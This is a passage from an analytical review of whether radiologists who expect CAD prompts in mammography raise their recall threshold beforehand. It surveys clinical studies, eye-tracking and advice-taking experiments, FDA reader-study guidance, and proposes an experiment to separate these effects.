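If readers raise alarms at about the rate they are used to, this should show up in clinics, where recalls have consequences and readers have years to adjust. The largest study in the City group's reviews is evidence against this. Fenton and colleagues studied 43 American centres, seven of which installed CAD during the study. With CAD, readers recalled 32% more women and sent 20% more for biopsy, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

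Other clinical results are closer to what homeostasis would predict. In 2004, Gur and colleagues published a study of recall and detection rates after the introduction of CAD. Alberdi and colleagues list it among the studies that found negligible effects on readers' performance. A smaller study from the Medical College of Wisconsin compared the recall rates of four radiologists who were reading for two sites during the same period, a community practice with CAD and a hospital without it. Ridley reports in *How will AI impact image interpretation process?* that they recalled 545 of 4,874 women at the site with CAD (11.2%, though the article prints 11.8%) and 876 of 7,946 at the other (11.0%). The difference was not significant.

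One of the Wisconsin researchers, Melissa Wein, had expected the software to increase recalls through the power of suggestion, and was checking whether it had. The data are reassuring on that point, but with samples of this size the true difference could easily be a percentage point in either direction. The two sites also served different women. One radiologist had nearly identical recall rates at both sites, one recalled more women with CAD, and another recalled more without it. The radiologist who had read the fewest cases with CAD had the highest recall rate when using it. Wein suggested a learning curve, which would fit the idea that readers raise fewer alarms themselves only after seeing how many the software adds, but with four radiologists the pattern could equally be chance.

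ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play in reading* describes a trial in which a single reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of women and two readers without it recalled 3.4%, while finding almost the same number of cancers. This comparison matters to a service deciding whether software can replace a second reader. But the two arrangements differ in both the number of readers and the use of CAD, so the higher recall rate does not show how CAD affected the threshold of the reader who used it.

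Even an unchanged recall rate would not prove that readers had compensated. The prompts might have had no effect on anyone, or might have added too few recalls to offset. In the UK trial, 82% of healthy cases had a false prompt, yet false recalls of those women rose only from 18.9% to 20.0%. Some readers might recall more women and others fewer, as in Wisconsin. A service that audits its recalls might also press its readers to keep within a limit, whatever software they use.

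Suppose that three readers each recall 50 of every 1,000 women, both before and after they get CAD. With CAD, the first stops recalling 15 doubtful cases on her own judgement, but the prompts lead her to recall 15 women. The second keeps her old threshold, then adds 15 recalls because of prompts and drops 15 because the software did not prompt them. The third ignores the software. Only the first has shifted her threshold in anticipation of the prompts. If each had made provisional decisions before the prompts appeared, the first would have recalled 35 women and the other two 50 each.

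## Does the threshold move? Experiments that record judgements before advice appears

The UK trial did not record what readers decided before they saw the prompts. Two sets of experiments recorded what people did before advice appeared, both when they expected it and when they didn't, but one measured eye movements and the other measured numerical estimates.

### A less thorough first look

Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, asked whether people search less carefully when they know that software will check the image after them. Fifty-two volunteers who were not expert readers each searched 100 computer-generated images with CAD and 100 without it, looking for clusters of microcalcifications. In the CAD condition, they searched first unaided and then again with prompts on the screen. An eye tracker recorded where 48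 of them looked.

The volunteers covered significantly less of the image before the prompts appeared than they did when no prompts were coming. Judging by the test statistic (t = 5.48 with 48 people), about four in five of them covered less, assuming the differences between people were roughly normally distributed. So expecting help changed what people did beforehand, at least in this laboratory task.

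However, the change was in how they searched. Coverage measures how much of the image is near a point where the eyes paused, which does not show a person's threshold. Calculating c for the first look would require the hits and false alarms that people would have registered at that stage, but the main results are about coverage and final answers.

A raised threshold could still have contributed. People often notice something at the edge of their vision and then look straight at it to check. Someone with a higher threshold might do this less often, and the eye tracker would then record lower coverage. The earlier assumption that a raised threshold leaves the searched area unchanged is therefore a simplification. But the result is explained more directly if people simply searched less, and this explanation doesn't require a higher threshold.

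The final answers are harder to interpret. The volunteers found far more of the targets that CAD marked when they used it than when they worked alone. For unmarked targets, there was no significant difference (p = 0.38). If people had searched less thoroughly at first and never compensated, they should have missed more unmarked targets with CAD. They may have compensated on the second look, when they could search the whole image again.

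The experiment may also have had too few unmarked targets to show a loss. In a later study, the Manchester group used what they describe as the same set-up and images, and left only 4 of the 40 targets in each set unmarked. If the first experiment had the same split, its 52 volunteers had a total of 208 chances to find an unmarked target in each condition. At the later study's unaided sensitivity of about 67%, a difference between conditions would have to reach roughly nine percentage points to stand out from chance. If coverage had dropped from 65% to 60% of the image and people had found proportionally fewer targets, sensitivity would have fallen by only about five points, and the experiment would probably not have detected it.

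The later paper also reports that specificity fell significantly with CAD in the safety-net experiment. The volunteers looked at a median of 48 false prompts and marked 14% of them, or about seven each. They also found more of the targets that CAD prompted, with no detectable drop in the others, so their total number of alarms must have risen. This is weak evidence against the strongest version of the homeostasis account, in which people return to their accustomed alarm rate. It is weak because the volunteers were new to the task and had no accustomed rate, and nobody had to deal with the women they would have recalled. The lower final specificity also doesn't rule out a stricter first look, since the false prompts came afterwards.

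### A tool that answers only when asked

In the first experiment in *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020), just over 40 non-expert volunteers searched some images with interactive CAD and others without it. The CAD prompts stayed hidden until a volunteer clicked on an area they found suspicious. If the software had a prompt for that area, it showed the prompt with a score from 1 to 100 for how likely the area was to be a target.

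This time, expecting the software made no detectable difference to how widely people searched. They covered 66.0% of the image with CAD and 65.1% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to 3.1 points. These figures include any looking they did after a prompt appeared, so they don't measure the first search alone. The contrast with the earlier study still makes sense, because users of interactive CAD have to find a suspicious area before they can ask about it, and the software can't help them with a target they never look at. People seem to search less when they expect the software to do some of the searching, not simply because they have software. The two studies used different volunteers, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

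In related work by Trafton Drew and colleagues, the marks were already visible. Godt's *Missing the mark* quotes them as saying that misses of unmarked targets clearly increased only when the software's main role was detection, not diagnosis. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* reports that they thought CAD could create a sense of certainty and lead to an incomplete search. Their results cannot separate the effect of expecting advice from the effect of seeing it, but they too suggest that the role people give the tool affects how they search.

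Interactive CAD also lets researchers see people wait for a prompt, because a person who notices a doubtful area can click on it before deciding. The reader in the City group's example waits in the same way, but in her head. The volunteers often clicked before deciding. In the experiment comparing CAD with unaided search, they queried a median of 107.5 places where the software had no prompt, and marked a median of 1.2% of them. They marked the place 92.8% of the time when a query brought up a true prompt, and 71.3% of the time when it brought up a false one.

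The volunteers were plainly deferring to the software, but it is less clear that they gave up marks they would have made alone. Clicking carried no penalty, so many queries may have been idle checks on places they never meant to mark. Sensitivity was 65.7% with CAD and 67.3% without, and the volunteers placed 0.22 false marks per image with CAD and 0.26 without. A stricter threshold would lower both figures, but neither difference was significant. The figures also cannot be converted into a value of c, because a volunteer could place several false marks on one image.

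### What people hear about the tool beforehand

Expectations depend on how good people believe the software is, and experimenters can change that belief. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told participants about either the benefits or the drawbacks of CAD before they started looking for cancers. The choice of message made no difference in the first experiment. When the warning about drawbacks was stronger in a second experiment, participants relied less on the software where it was wrong. A third experiment, where cancers were rarer, had a similar result.

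Patterson and Kunar describe the effect as a more exhaustive search by people who believed the software was less accurate. That would fit the safety-net result, since people who trust the software less have more reason to search carefully themselves. But over-reliance shows up in errors that people make after they see the software's cues. People who had heard a strong warning might have searched more widely, lowered their threshold, or paid less attention to the cues, and any of these would reduce the errors.

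The milder message, a few sentences about the software's faults, did not change behaviour. An experimenter who compares "expecting a good tool" with "expecting a poor tool" may therefore find no difference simply because participants did not take the description seriously.

### Expected and unexpected advice

Psychologists who study advice usually ask people for a numerical estimate, show them someone else's, and then let them revise their own. Participants normally know from the start that advice is coming. In *The advice less taken*, Rebholz and Hütter (2022) asked whether this knowledge affects the results. They ran five experiments and published their plans for each in advance. The experiments varied how much reason participants had to expect advice, either from person to person or from question to question.

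The usual measure of how much people use advice is the share of the distance they move towards it:

weight of advice = 100 × (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses that a picture contains 400 objects, hears 600 and settles on 450, they have moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, so they have given it a weight of 25%. Rebholz and Hütter predicted that people who expected advice would give it more weight, partly because they would treat their first answer as provisional. They also predicted that these people's first estimates would be less extreme and less variable, because they thought people expecting another opinion would consider a broader range of views before answering.

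The last column of the results table gives the weight of advice when people had more reason to expect it, minus the weight when they had less.

| Experiment | People | What they estimated | How expectation varied | First estimates when advice was expected | Difference in weight, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Carbon footprints of products | One group knew about the advice, the other did not | No clear difference | −1.0 (−6.3 to 4.3) |
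| 2 | 292 | Carbon footprints of products | One group knew about the advice, the other did not | Less extreme and less variable | −1.6 (−6.1 to 2.8) |
| 3 | 119 | Carbon footprints of products | Each person heard "80%" or "20%" chance of advice before each question | More extreme, about equally variable | +4.6 (1.5 to 7.8) |
| 4 | 297 | Objects in a photograph | Each person heard "80%" or "20%" before each question | No clear difference | +2.3 (1.0 to 3.6) |
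| 5 | 1,111 | Coloured squares in a picture | One group heard "80%", the other "20%" | No clear difference | +0.2 (−3.0 to 3.5) |

The first estimates are the closest thing in these experiments to a provisional decision, and there is little evidence that expecting advice changed them. In Experiment 2, the average estimates differed significantly in the predicted direction, but the Bayes factor was 0.16, which means that the data were about six times as probable if expectation had no effect as if it had one. Experiment 3 found a change in the opposite direction. Rebholz and Hütter conclude that they have no unequivocal evidence of an effect on first estimates.

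Expecting advice increased the weight people gave it only in Experiments 3 and 4, where each person made a first estimate, saw the advice and revised the estimate before moving on to the next question. In the other three experiments, people made all their first estimates before going back through the questions with advice. Rebholz and Hütter speculate that moving on to the next question may make people regard the previous one as finished, whatever they expect to happen later.

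Second-reader CAD resembles Experiments 3 and 4 in that the prompts appear straight after the first look at each case. But a reader who always has CAD expects prompts every time, and her expectation does not switch between 80% and 20%, which makes her more like participants in the informed groups of Experiments 1 and 2. It is hard to say which design is the better guide to clinical practice.

The manipulation in Experiments 3 and 4 was also weaker than it looks. Participants received advice on eight of the nine questions (89%) when told it was very likely, and on eight of the eleven (73%) when told it was very unlikely. Anyone who kept track would have learned to expect advice on most questions regardless of the announcement, so these experiments may understate the effect of a real difference in expectation.

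On the other four questions, no advice appeared and the participant went straight on to the next question. Advice had seemed very likely on only one of these. Such questions could show what happens when people leave an answer provisional and then get no help, but Rebholz and Hütter included them to make the announcements believable, and one question per person is too little data to measure this.

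Participants who expected advice also expected a chance to revise their answers. Rebholz and Hütter note that they cannot separate the effects of these two expectations, and propose adding a group that expects to revise its answers but not to receive advice. The same problem would arise with CAD, where a reader may begin with "no recall" only because she can change it later.

### Why a number can stay the same when a threshold moves

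Rebholz and Hütter's results on first estimates don't count against an anticipatory shift in the threshold, because an estimate shows only what a person believes. A decision to recall also depends on how strong that belief must be before the person acts.

Suppose a reader working alone recalls any woman whose chance of cancer she puts above 3%, but raises that threshold to 6% when she expects prompts. If she thinks a woman has a 4% chance of cancer, she recalls the woman only when working alone. An experiment that recorded only her percentage estimates would find no effect of expecting prompts, although her threshold had doubled.

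People estimating quantities also lack the reasons for raising a threshold. Rebholz and Hütter rewarded people for estimates close to the true value, whether too high or too low. Participants didn't have to choose between risking a miss and risking a false alarm, and they had no limit on alarms to make them hold back. So even if expecting advice has no effect on estimates, it could still make a reader stricter about recalls.

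Their findings raise the possibility, which the conjecture leaves out, that expecting advice leaves people's first answers unchanged but makes them more willing to revise those answers. In screening, such a reader would make the same provisional recalls as she would alone, but the prompts, and perhaps their absence, would then sway her more than they would someone who had not expected them. Expectation would still cause some of her errors, but researchers could not detect this by recording her provisional decisions.

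Researchers could separate belief from threshold by asking people first for the percentage chance of cancer and then for a decision about whether to recall the woman. If people who expect advice recall fewer women at the same stated percentage, they have raised their threshold. If they give lower percentages but still recall at the same percentage, the change is in how they see or judge the evidence. This comparison requires the percentages to mean the same thing in both conditions, and they may not. Another method is to have people choose a cut-off on a numerical scale before they see the evidence for a case, so that the experimenter can read the threshold directly. That would be easy in an artificial task but not with mammograms, because people don't see how suspicious a mammogram is as a number.

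### Radiologists who commit themselves first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, read X-rays of 40 dogs and decide whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight had to enter provisional answers for every finding before they could see the output, and could then change them.

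The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it slightly more often, on 91% of findings compared with 89% for those who answered first. The difference was clearer around the AI's cut-off of 60% confidence, at which it flagged a finding with a red triangle. The eleven who saw the flags immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for the eight who answered first. Those eight hardly changed any answers after seeing the flags, so little of their smaller jump can be due to them. It probably reflects real differences between the images. Most of the extra jump in the other group looks like a reaction to the flags.

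The eight radiologists who committed to their answers before seeing the AI's advice later changed only 70 of 10,560. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew one that it had not flagged. They had initially left out roughly 450 flagged findings (calculated from the published percentages), so they added only about one in ten of these after seeing the advice.

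If these radiologists had been holding back doubtful answers until they saw the AI's advice, they should usually have acted on it, and they did not. Either they were not waiting for the advice, or they were waiting and then found it unconvincing. Some evidence points to the second possibility. They rated the AI as useful on only 17% of images, and some complained that it was often wrong and made them spend extra time. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that reopening a finished case takes mental effort, so people may stick to an answer even if the advice gives them some reason to change it.

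They changed so few answers that their final ones are a fair approximation of their provisional ones. Judged against the majority view of the experts who had labelled the images earlier, their final false-positive rate was 9% and they missed 17% of the findings present. These rates give a c of about 0.19 and a d' of about 2.3. The provisional c depends on how many of the changes were correct, but it must have been roughly between 0.15 and 0.3. This is a rare case where we can estimate the threshold of professionals who know that advice is coming but have not yet seen it.

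There is no baseline to compare the estimate with, though, because every participant expected the AI. They all attended an orientation session about the study's purpose, read a description of the tool and took a short test on what its output meant. The only difference between the groups was when they saw the advice. For the radiologists who saw it immediately, c was about 0.20, but that figure reflects both their own threshold and their reaction to the flags. If expecting the AI had made all nineteen radiologists stricter by the same amount, the results would look the same. To test for such a shift, Fogliato and colleagues would have needed a third group that read the same X-rays knowing that no AI output would appear.

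The 10 to 13 experts who labelled the images earlier might serve as a rough comparison group if they worked without the tool. One could compare how readily each of them reported a finding with how readily the eight radiologists did in their first judgements. But the experts' labels also define the correct answers, and labelling was a different job, so a difference in threshold would not show that expecting advice caused it.

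Fogliato and colleagues asked for both a percentage and a decision, as the test described above requires. For findings that participants reported but the AI did not flag, the average stated likelihood was 75% among those who saw the AI's output immediately and 77% among those who answered first. A much stricter group should have reported only findings it considered more likely, so its average should have been higher. The similarity suggests that the timing of the output had little effect on the threshold. This evidence is weak because about three-quarters of all the percentages stayed at 0%, the slider's starting position, and some participants may never have touched the slider.

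The procedure also gave the radiologists little reason to hold back doubtful findings before the advice appeared. They could withdraw a finding after seeing the advice as easily as add one, whereas readers in second-reader CAD are not supposed to withdraw a recall. Their answers did not affect any animal's treatment, and no clinic had to follow up the findings they reported. An anticipatory shift might therefore be smaller here than in screening, even if the conjecture is right. But every answer defaulted to "no", so an unsure radiologist could leave a finding unreported by doing nothing. That could produce a high threshold with or without AI.

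The time spent on each image doesn't clearly answer the question either. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, although one group worked in two stages, answering first without the AI's output and then with it. The radiologists in that group often spent little time on the AI's output. They may have made a quicker first assessment because they knew a second stage was coming, or the other group may have taken longer because they also had the AI's output to consider. Without a group that expected no AI, there is no way to tell whether the first assessment was shorter than usual.

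### Anticipation is different from loss of skill

A person who has used a tool for a long time may also get worse at working without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after their centres introduced AI, endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it. Many people took this as a sign that doctors were losing skill.

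An anticipatory shift, by contrast, should disappear when people know they are working alone. The doctors in the unassisted colonoscopies had no AI, so they could not have put off decisions until it gave advice. Loss of skill could not easily explain the safety-net experiment either, because the volunteers had only just learned to look for the targets, and the same people covered more of the image when they knew no prompts were coming.

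Unaided detection can fall even if people see as well as before. An endoscopist used to AI might still recognise adenomas well but search the bowel less patiently, or set a higher threshold for removing doubtful tissue. Either change would lower the detection rate. If these habits began because the endoscopist expected help, and persisted when that help was absent, an anticipatory shift could look like lost skill after long use.

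Comparing a reader's provisional decisions only with her record from before CAD therefore can't show whether expecting prompts shifts her threshold. Suppose she recalled 50 women in every 1,000 before her clinic bought CAD, and now makes 35 provisional recalls per 1,000 when she expects prompts. If she also recalls 35 in sessions where she knows the software is off, the change has become part of how she reads, and expecting prompts on a particular case adds nothing to it. If she recalls 50 in those sessions, the shift depends on her expecting prompts.

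## How evaluations miss these errors, and what might reduce them

Researchers often measure a tool's harmful influence by counting how many correct judgements people abandon after seeing wrong advice, as Pesapane's group did in Milan. That count includes errors that begin when the advice appears, but misses those caused by an anticipatory shift. If a reader raises her threshold in advance, her answer has already changed when researchers first record it, so she has no correct judgement to abandon.

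Suppose the reader in the numerical example moves her threshold from 1.0 to 1.31 because she expects prompts. Among 1,000 women with cancer, she provisionally recalls 754, and the prompts lead her to recall another 143, for a total of 897. Without the software, she would have recalled about 70 of those 143 women anyway, as well as 17 others who now get neither a prompt nor a recall. Her log still looks like a complete success, because it contains 143 corrections and no abandoned recalls. The 17 women's entries read "no recall" both before and after the software's output, exactly like those of women whose cancers she could not see.

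Povyakalo and colleagues criticise another shortcut, in which researchers count the cancers that unaided readers missed but the software marked. In the example, the software marks 127 of the 159 cancers the reader misses alone, so it seems able to help 127 women. With the software, she finds only about 56 more, because she dismisses 53 of the useful prompts and loses 17 cancers to her raised threshold. Researchers who use this shortcut assume that software cannot make a reader worse. The ImageChecker's manufacturer similarly claimed on the product's label that correct use did not increase the potential for missed lesions.

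### The same session or separate ones

Most reader studies of CAD compare the same readers with and without it. In a sequential design, each reader judges a case unaided, then sees the prompts and judges it again in the same sitting. In an independent design, each reader judges the cases with and without the software in separate sessions, and knows during the unaided session that no prompts will come. The UK trial used an independent design.

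The designs use different baselines. The reader in the example would produce these results:

| Reading | Cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, in a separate session | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Provisional, expecting prompts | 75.4% | 9.4% |
| Final, after seeing the prompts | 89.7% | 15.9% |

A sequential study would compare the bottom two rows, using the wrong baseline and so exaggerating both the software's benefit and its harm. It would show a gain in sensitivity of 14.3 percentage points, but the gain over reading with no advice expected is 5.6 points. It would also show 6.5 points of extra false alarms, although the reader recalls just as many healthy women with the software as she did alone.

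Researchers can avoid much of this distortion by comparing ROC curves, because her provisional and unaided readings lie on the same curve. But if expecting prompts also makes her search less carefully, as it did the volunteers in the safety-net experiment, her provisional curve will be lower than her unaided one. A sequential study will then exaggerate the benefit, whichever measure researchers use.

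Separate sessions give a fairer baseline, but they make small effects hard to detect because readers often change their minds for reasons unrelated to the software. In the UK trial, about 17% of paired decisions differed. Much of that variation disappears in a sequential study, where the second judgement starts from the first. Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010), in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, compared the designs using data from two large CAD studies. They describe a crossover design with separate sessions as the approach considered most valid, and sequential reading as quicker and cheaper but possibly biased.

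Clinical studies involve a similar choice. AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* reports a talk by the imaging researcher Robert Nishikawa on studies that follow a screening service over time. He argued that researchers should look for smaller and less advanced cancers rather than count the cancers found, because CAD helps find cancers earlier but ultimately does not change the detection rate. Studies that record each patient's result with and without CAD measure its effect directly, though he warned that they have important downsides. An anticipatory shift would be one if the reader is waiting for prompts when giving the "without CAD" result.

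### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's guidance on reader studies gives the sequential design as an example for software that works only as a second reader, and the crossover design for software that readers can consult throughout. The FDA therefore suggests the design with the more vulnerable baseline for software whose users make a provisional decision before seeing its advice. The recommendations are not binding, but the FDA still listed them as final in July 2026.

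The FDA also recommends an ROC measure for the main comparison, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. A raised threshold would mostly distort the secondary results, which are the ones that help a clinic predict how many women it will recall.

In an appendix, the FDA comes close to describing an anticipatory shift. It warns that readers in a sequential study may "undercall" the unaided reading, making the software look more helpful than it is. The FDA does not explain why readers might do this, and it presents the problem only as a possibility. A sequential study also gives readers extra time on each case. If normal use of the product would not, researchers could mistake the effect of the extra time for the effect of the software.

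To discourage undercalling, the FDA suggests randomly choosing some cases to be read only without aid, and telling the reader which they are after she gives her first answer. Since any first answer could be her last, a reader who is waiting for more information has less reason to wait, but still has some. In the numerical example, the ideal provisional threshold is 1.63 if prompts always follow, 1.37 if the researchers withhold them on one case in five, and 1.17 if they withhold them on half.

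This method also cannot measure how much undercalling remains. The reader gives all her first answers with the same expectation of advice, so the unaided-only cases are not a truly unaided baseline. To get one, researchers need some cases that she knows from the start she will judge alone.

### When gains and losses cancel

Even with a fair baseline, an average can hide harm. Godt reports that in the first experiment by Drew and colleagues, observers found 97% of the targets that the software marked and 56% of those it did not, while people working without it found 81%. If marked and unmarked targets were equally hard to see, the average effect would depend on the share of targets the software marked. Observers would find 89% of all targets if it marked 80% of them, but only 72% if it marked 40%. If it marked about 61%, the average would be the same as without the software, even though observers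 would find 16 percentage points more of the marked targets and 25 points fewer of the unmarked ones.

The City group thinks the mix of cases produced a similar balance in the UK trial, so a clinic with different patients or readers could see a net benefit or a net harm. Alberdi and colleagues therefore recommend grouping cases and readers so that CAD has a fairly consistent effect within each group, then weighting each group's result by how common it is in the clinic. Ideally, a clinic could identify these groups before introducing the software. The City group measured difficulty by the share of readers who missed a cancer, but this was only a first step because no clinic has fifty people read every mammogram.

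A sequential study misses the error even when the cases are grouped. The reader in the example recalls 75.4% of unmarked cancers both before and after the prompts appear, so the software seems to have had no effect on them. The loss is visible only by comparison with the separate session, in which she recalls 84.1%.

### Recording what the reader noticed

A designer might require readers to record a provisional decision before they see the prompts. Alberdi and colleagues warn that this could leave a raised threshold unchanged, and that the extra step could make matters worse by adding to time pressure. *Who Goes First?* required such decisions but had no comparison group working without AI.

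In the handbook chapter, the City group suggests asking readers to mark every feature they are considering before the prompts appear. A reader who noticed a doubtful area but decided against recall would still have to mark it, which would help researchers distinguish a raised threshold from a failure to look.

The chapter also suggests that the software could leave out prompts on areas the reader has already marked, to reduce her workload. Combining the two ideas might discourage waiting, because a reader who marked a doubtful area would know that no prompt would appear there. But she could get round this by leaving the area unmarked, and the City group expects busy readers to be tempted to use all the help available. The chapter reports no test of these proposals.

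### Telling readers to disregard a missing prompt

A simpler approach is to tell readers to ignore the absence of prompts. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that readers could do this, since their reaction may be involuntary. They also call the instruction suboptimal because it discards the evidence that a missing prompt provides.

In the numerical example, a reader who obeyed perfectly and kept her threshold at 1.0 would get less than half of the reduction in combined error possible with the best threshold, but she would find the most cancers.

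The instruction also comes too late to prevent an anticipatory shift. A reader can disregard every missing prompt and still have raised her threshold before the software displayed anything. She would need an instruction such as "decide as if you had no software", but if she doesn't know that her threshold has moved, she can't tell whether she is following it. A clinic could check by comparing her provisional recall rate with her rate in sessions without the software.

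### Training with the tool's mistakes

Training could include examples of cancers the software missed. Alberdi and colleagues compare this with flight simulators, which expose pilots to an unrealistically high rate of mechanical failure. They think planting fictitious cases with wrong CAD output in readers' normal workload would probably be more effective, but also more controversial. These cases would be rare, but frequent enough to remind readers of the errors the software can make.

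Planted cases would show readers the kind of miss they seldom learn about in the clinic. If the reader in the example came to believe that the software missed 40% of cancers instead of 20%, her ideal provisional threshold would fall from 1.63 to 1.28. Seeing missed cancers should make a reader less willing to wait for prompts, but seeing many false prompts could make her raise her threshold to allow for more alarms.

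Planted cancers would also make cancer seem more common, which could lower readers' thresholds with or without the software. To control for this, researchers would have to give another group the same planted cancers with correct prompts.

Explaining why a tool makes mistakes could even increase reliance on it. Alberdi and colleagues cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who knew why an aid made errors were more likely to trust it and follow its advice. Kunar and Watson found that strong warnings reduced over-reliance, but they measured it by the errors people made after the software's output appeared.

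### Fitting the tool to the user and the task

Designers could also adjust how readily the tool gives alerts. Gadala and colleagues tested this with a simulated spell-checker that highlighted suspected errors without suggesting corrections. Forty-seven people each edited four passages of about 650 words, two easy and two difficult. At each difficulty level, the spell-checker used a sensitive setting for one passage and a less sensitive setting for the other.

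In an easy passage, the sensitive setting highlighted all 13 planted misspellings and 9 correct words, while the stricter one highlighted 7 of the misspellings and 3 correct words. Both settings made nine mistakes, but the sensitive one's were all false alerts, while six of the stricter one's were misses. In the difficult passages, the settings again made the same number of mistakes, twelve each, with a different balance of misses and false alerts.

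On average, the setting made little difference. People left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the stricter one. In a difficult passage, they left 11.6 with the sensitive setting and 12.0 with the stricter one. But in easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the stricter one. In difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

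These results are promising but tentative. Gadala and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the better setting depended on a person's ability, looking at easy and difficult passages separately. Only one was significant (p = 0.040), which could easily be chance across eight tests. They found stronger evidence that the better setting depended on ability and difficulty together, with significant results in three of four analyses, although all four used the same edited passages. Users may not be able to choose the better setting themselves. The 35 people who preferred one setting showed no significant tendency to prefer the one that had helped them more.

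The experiment could not detect an anticipatory shift, because nobody edited without the spell-checker or recorded a judgement before seeing the highlights. The spell-checker's setting might have changed people's own thresholds, how they searched, or which errors they had help with.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest making the software more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss. If designers could do this, the software would mark more of the doubtful cancers that a reader holds off reporting while she waits for its advice. Her raised threshold would then do less damage, even if she didn't change it.

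### An experiment that could separate the accounts

None of these studies tested a way to reduce the shift that comes from expecting advice, because none compared people's first judgements when they expected advice and when they did not. Researchers who made this comparison could also investigate why the threshold moves.

Readers would work through cases in blocks. Before each block, the researchers would tell them that prompts were either very likely or very unlikely, and would then show prompts on a random 90% or 10% of cases, respectively. Each reader would do both kinds of block, in random order. Cases without an expected prompt would show what readers do with the alarms they had held back, and cases with an unexpected prompt would show how readers react to output they had little reason to wait for. Another group would expect a second look at each case but no software, since the chance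 to revise might be enough to make people hold back.

Readers would give a percentage chance of cancer and then a recall decision before learning whether prompts would appear. Researchers could then separate a change in belief from a change in threshold, and use the percentages to draw ROC curves. An eye tracker would show whether readers who recalled fewer women had failed to look at the cancers. If readers' first judgements were the same in both kinds of block, any harm must have come later, from how they used the output.

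To find out why a threshold moved, the researchers would give different groups software with different error rates and tell them the rates. The table gives the provisional thresholds that the numerical example predicts for a reader who makes the best use of the information and for one who keeps her false-alarm rate the same as when she works alone. Both readers have a threshold of 1.0 when working alone.

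| Cancers the software misses | Healthy cases it falsely marks | Threshold if she waits for information | Threshold if she makes room for alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.13 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 30% | 1.97 | 1.31 |
| 40% | 5% | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| 40% | 30% | 1.28 | 1.31 |

If a reader is waiting for information, her threshold should depend mainly on how many cancers the software misses, and more false prompts should lower it slightly. If she is making room for alarms, the misses should not affect her threshold, and more false prompts should raise it. Readers will not adjust this precisely, but researchers could still see which way their thresholds moved. Participants should read the error rates and also practise on cases where the software makes errors at those rates.

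With 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases in each kind of block, the estimate of one reader's shift would have a standard error of about 0.2, too large to detect a shift of 0.31 reliably. Averaging over 20 readers in each group would reduce this to about 0.05, before allowing for real differences between readers. The high proportion of cancers in the test would also affect readers' thresholds, an effect the FDA calls context bias. The experiment could therefore show whether and why expecting prompts moves the threshold, but not how far it moves in a clinic.

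Researchers could use the same design to test a remedy. For example, they might ask a randomly chosen half of the readers to mark every doubtful area before the prompts appear, then check whether expecting prompts has less effect on those readers' first decisions.
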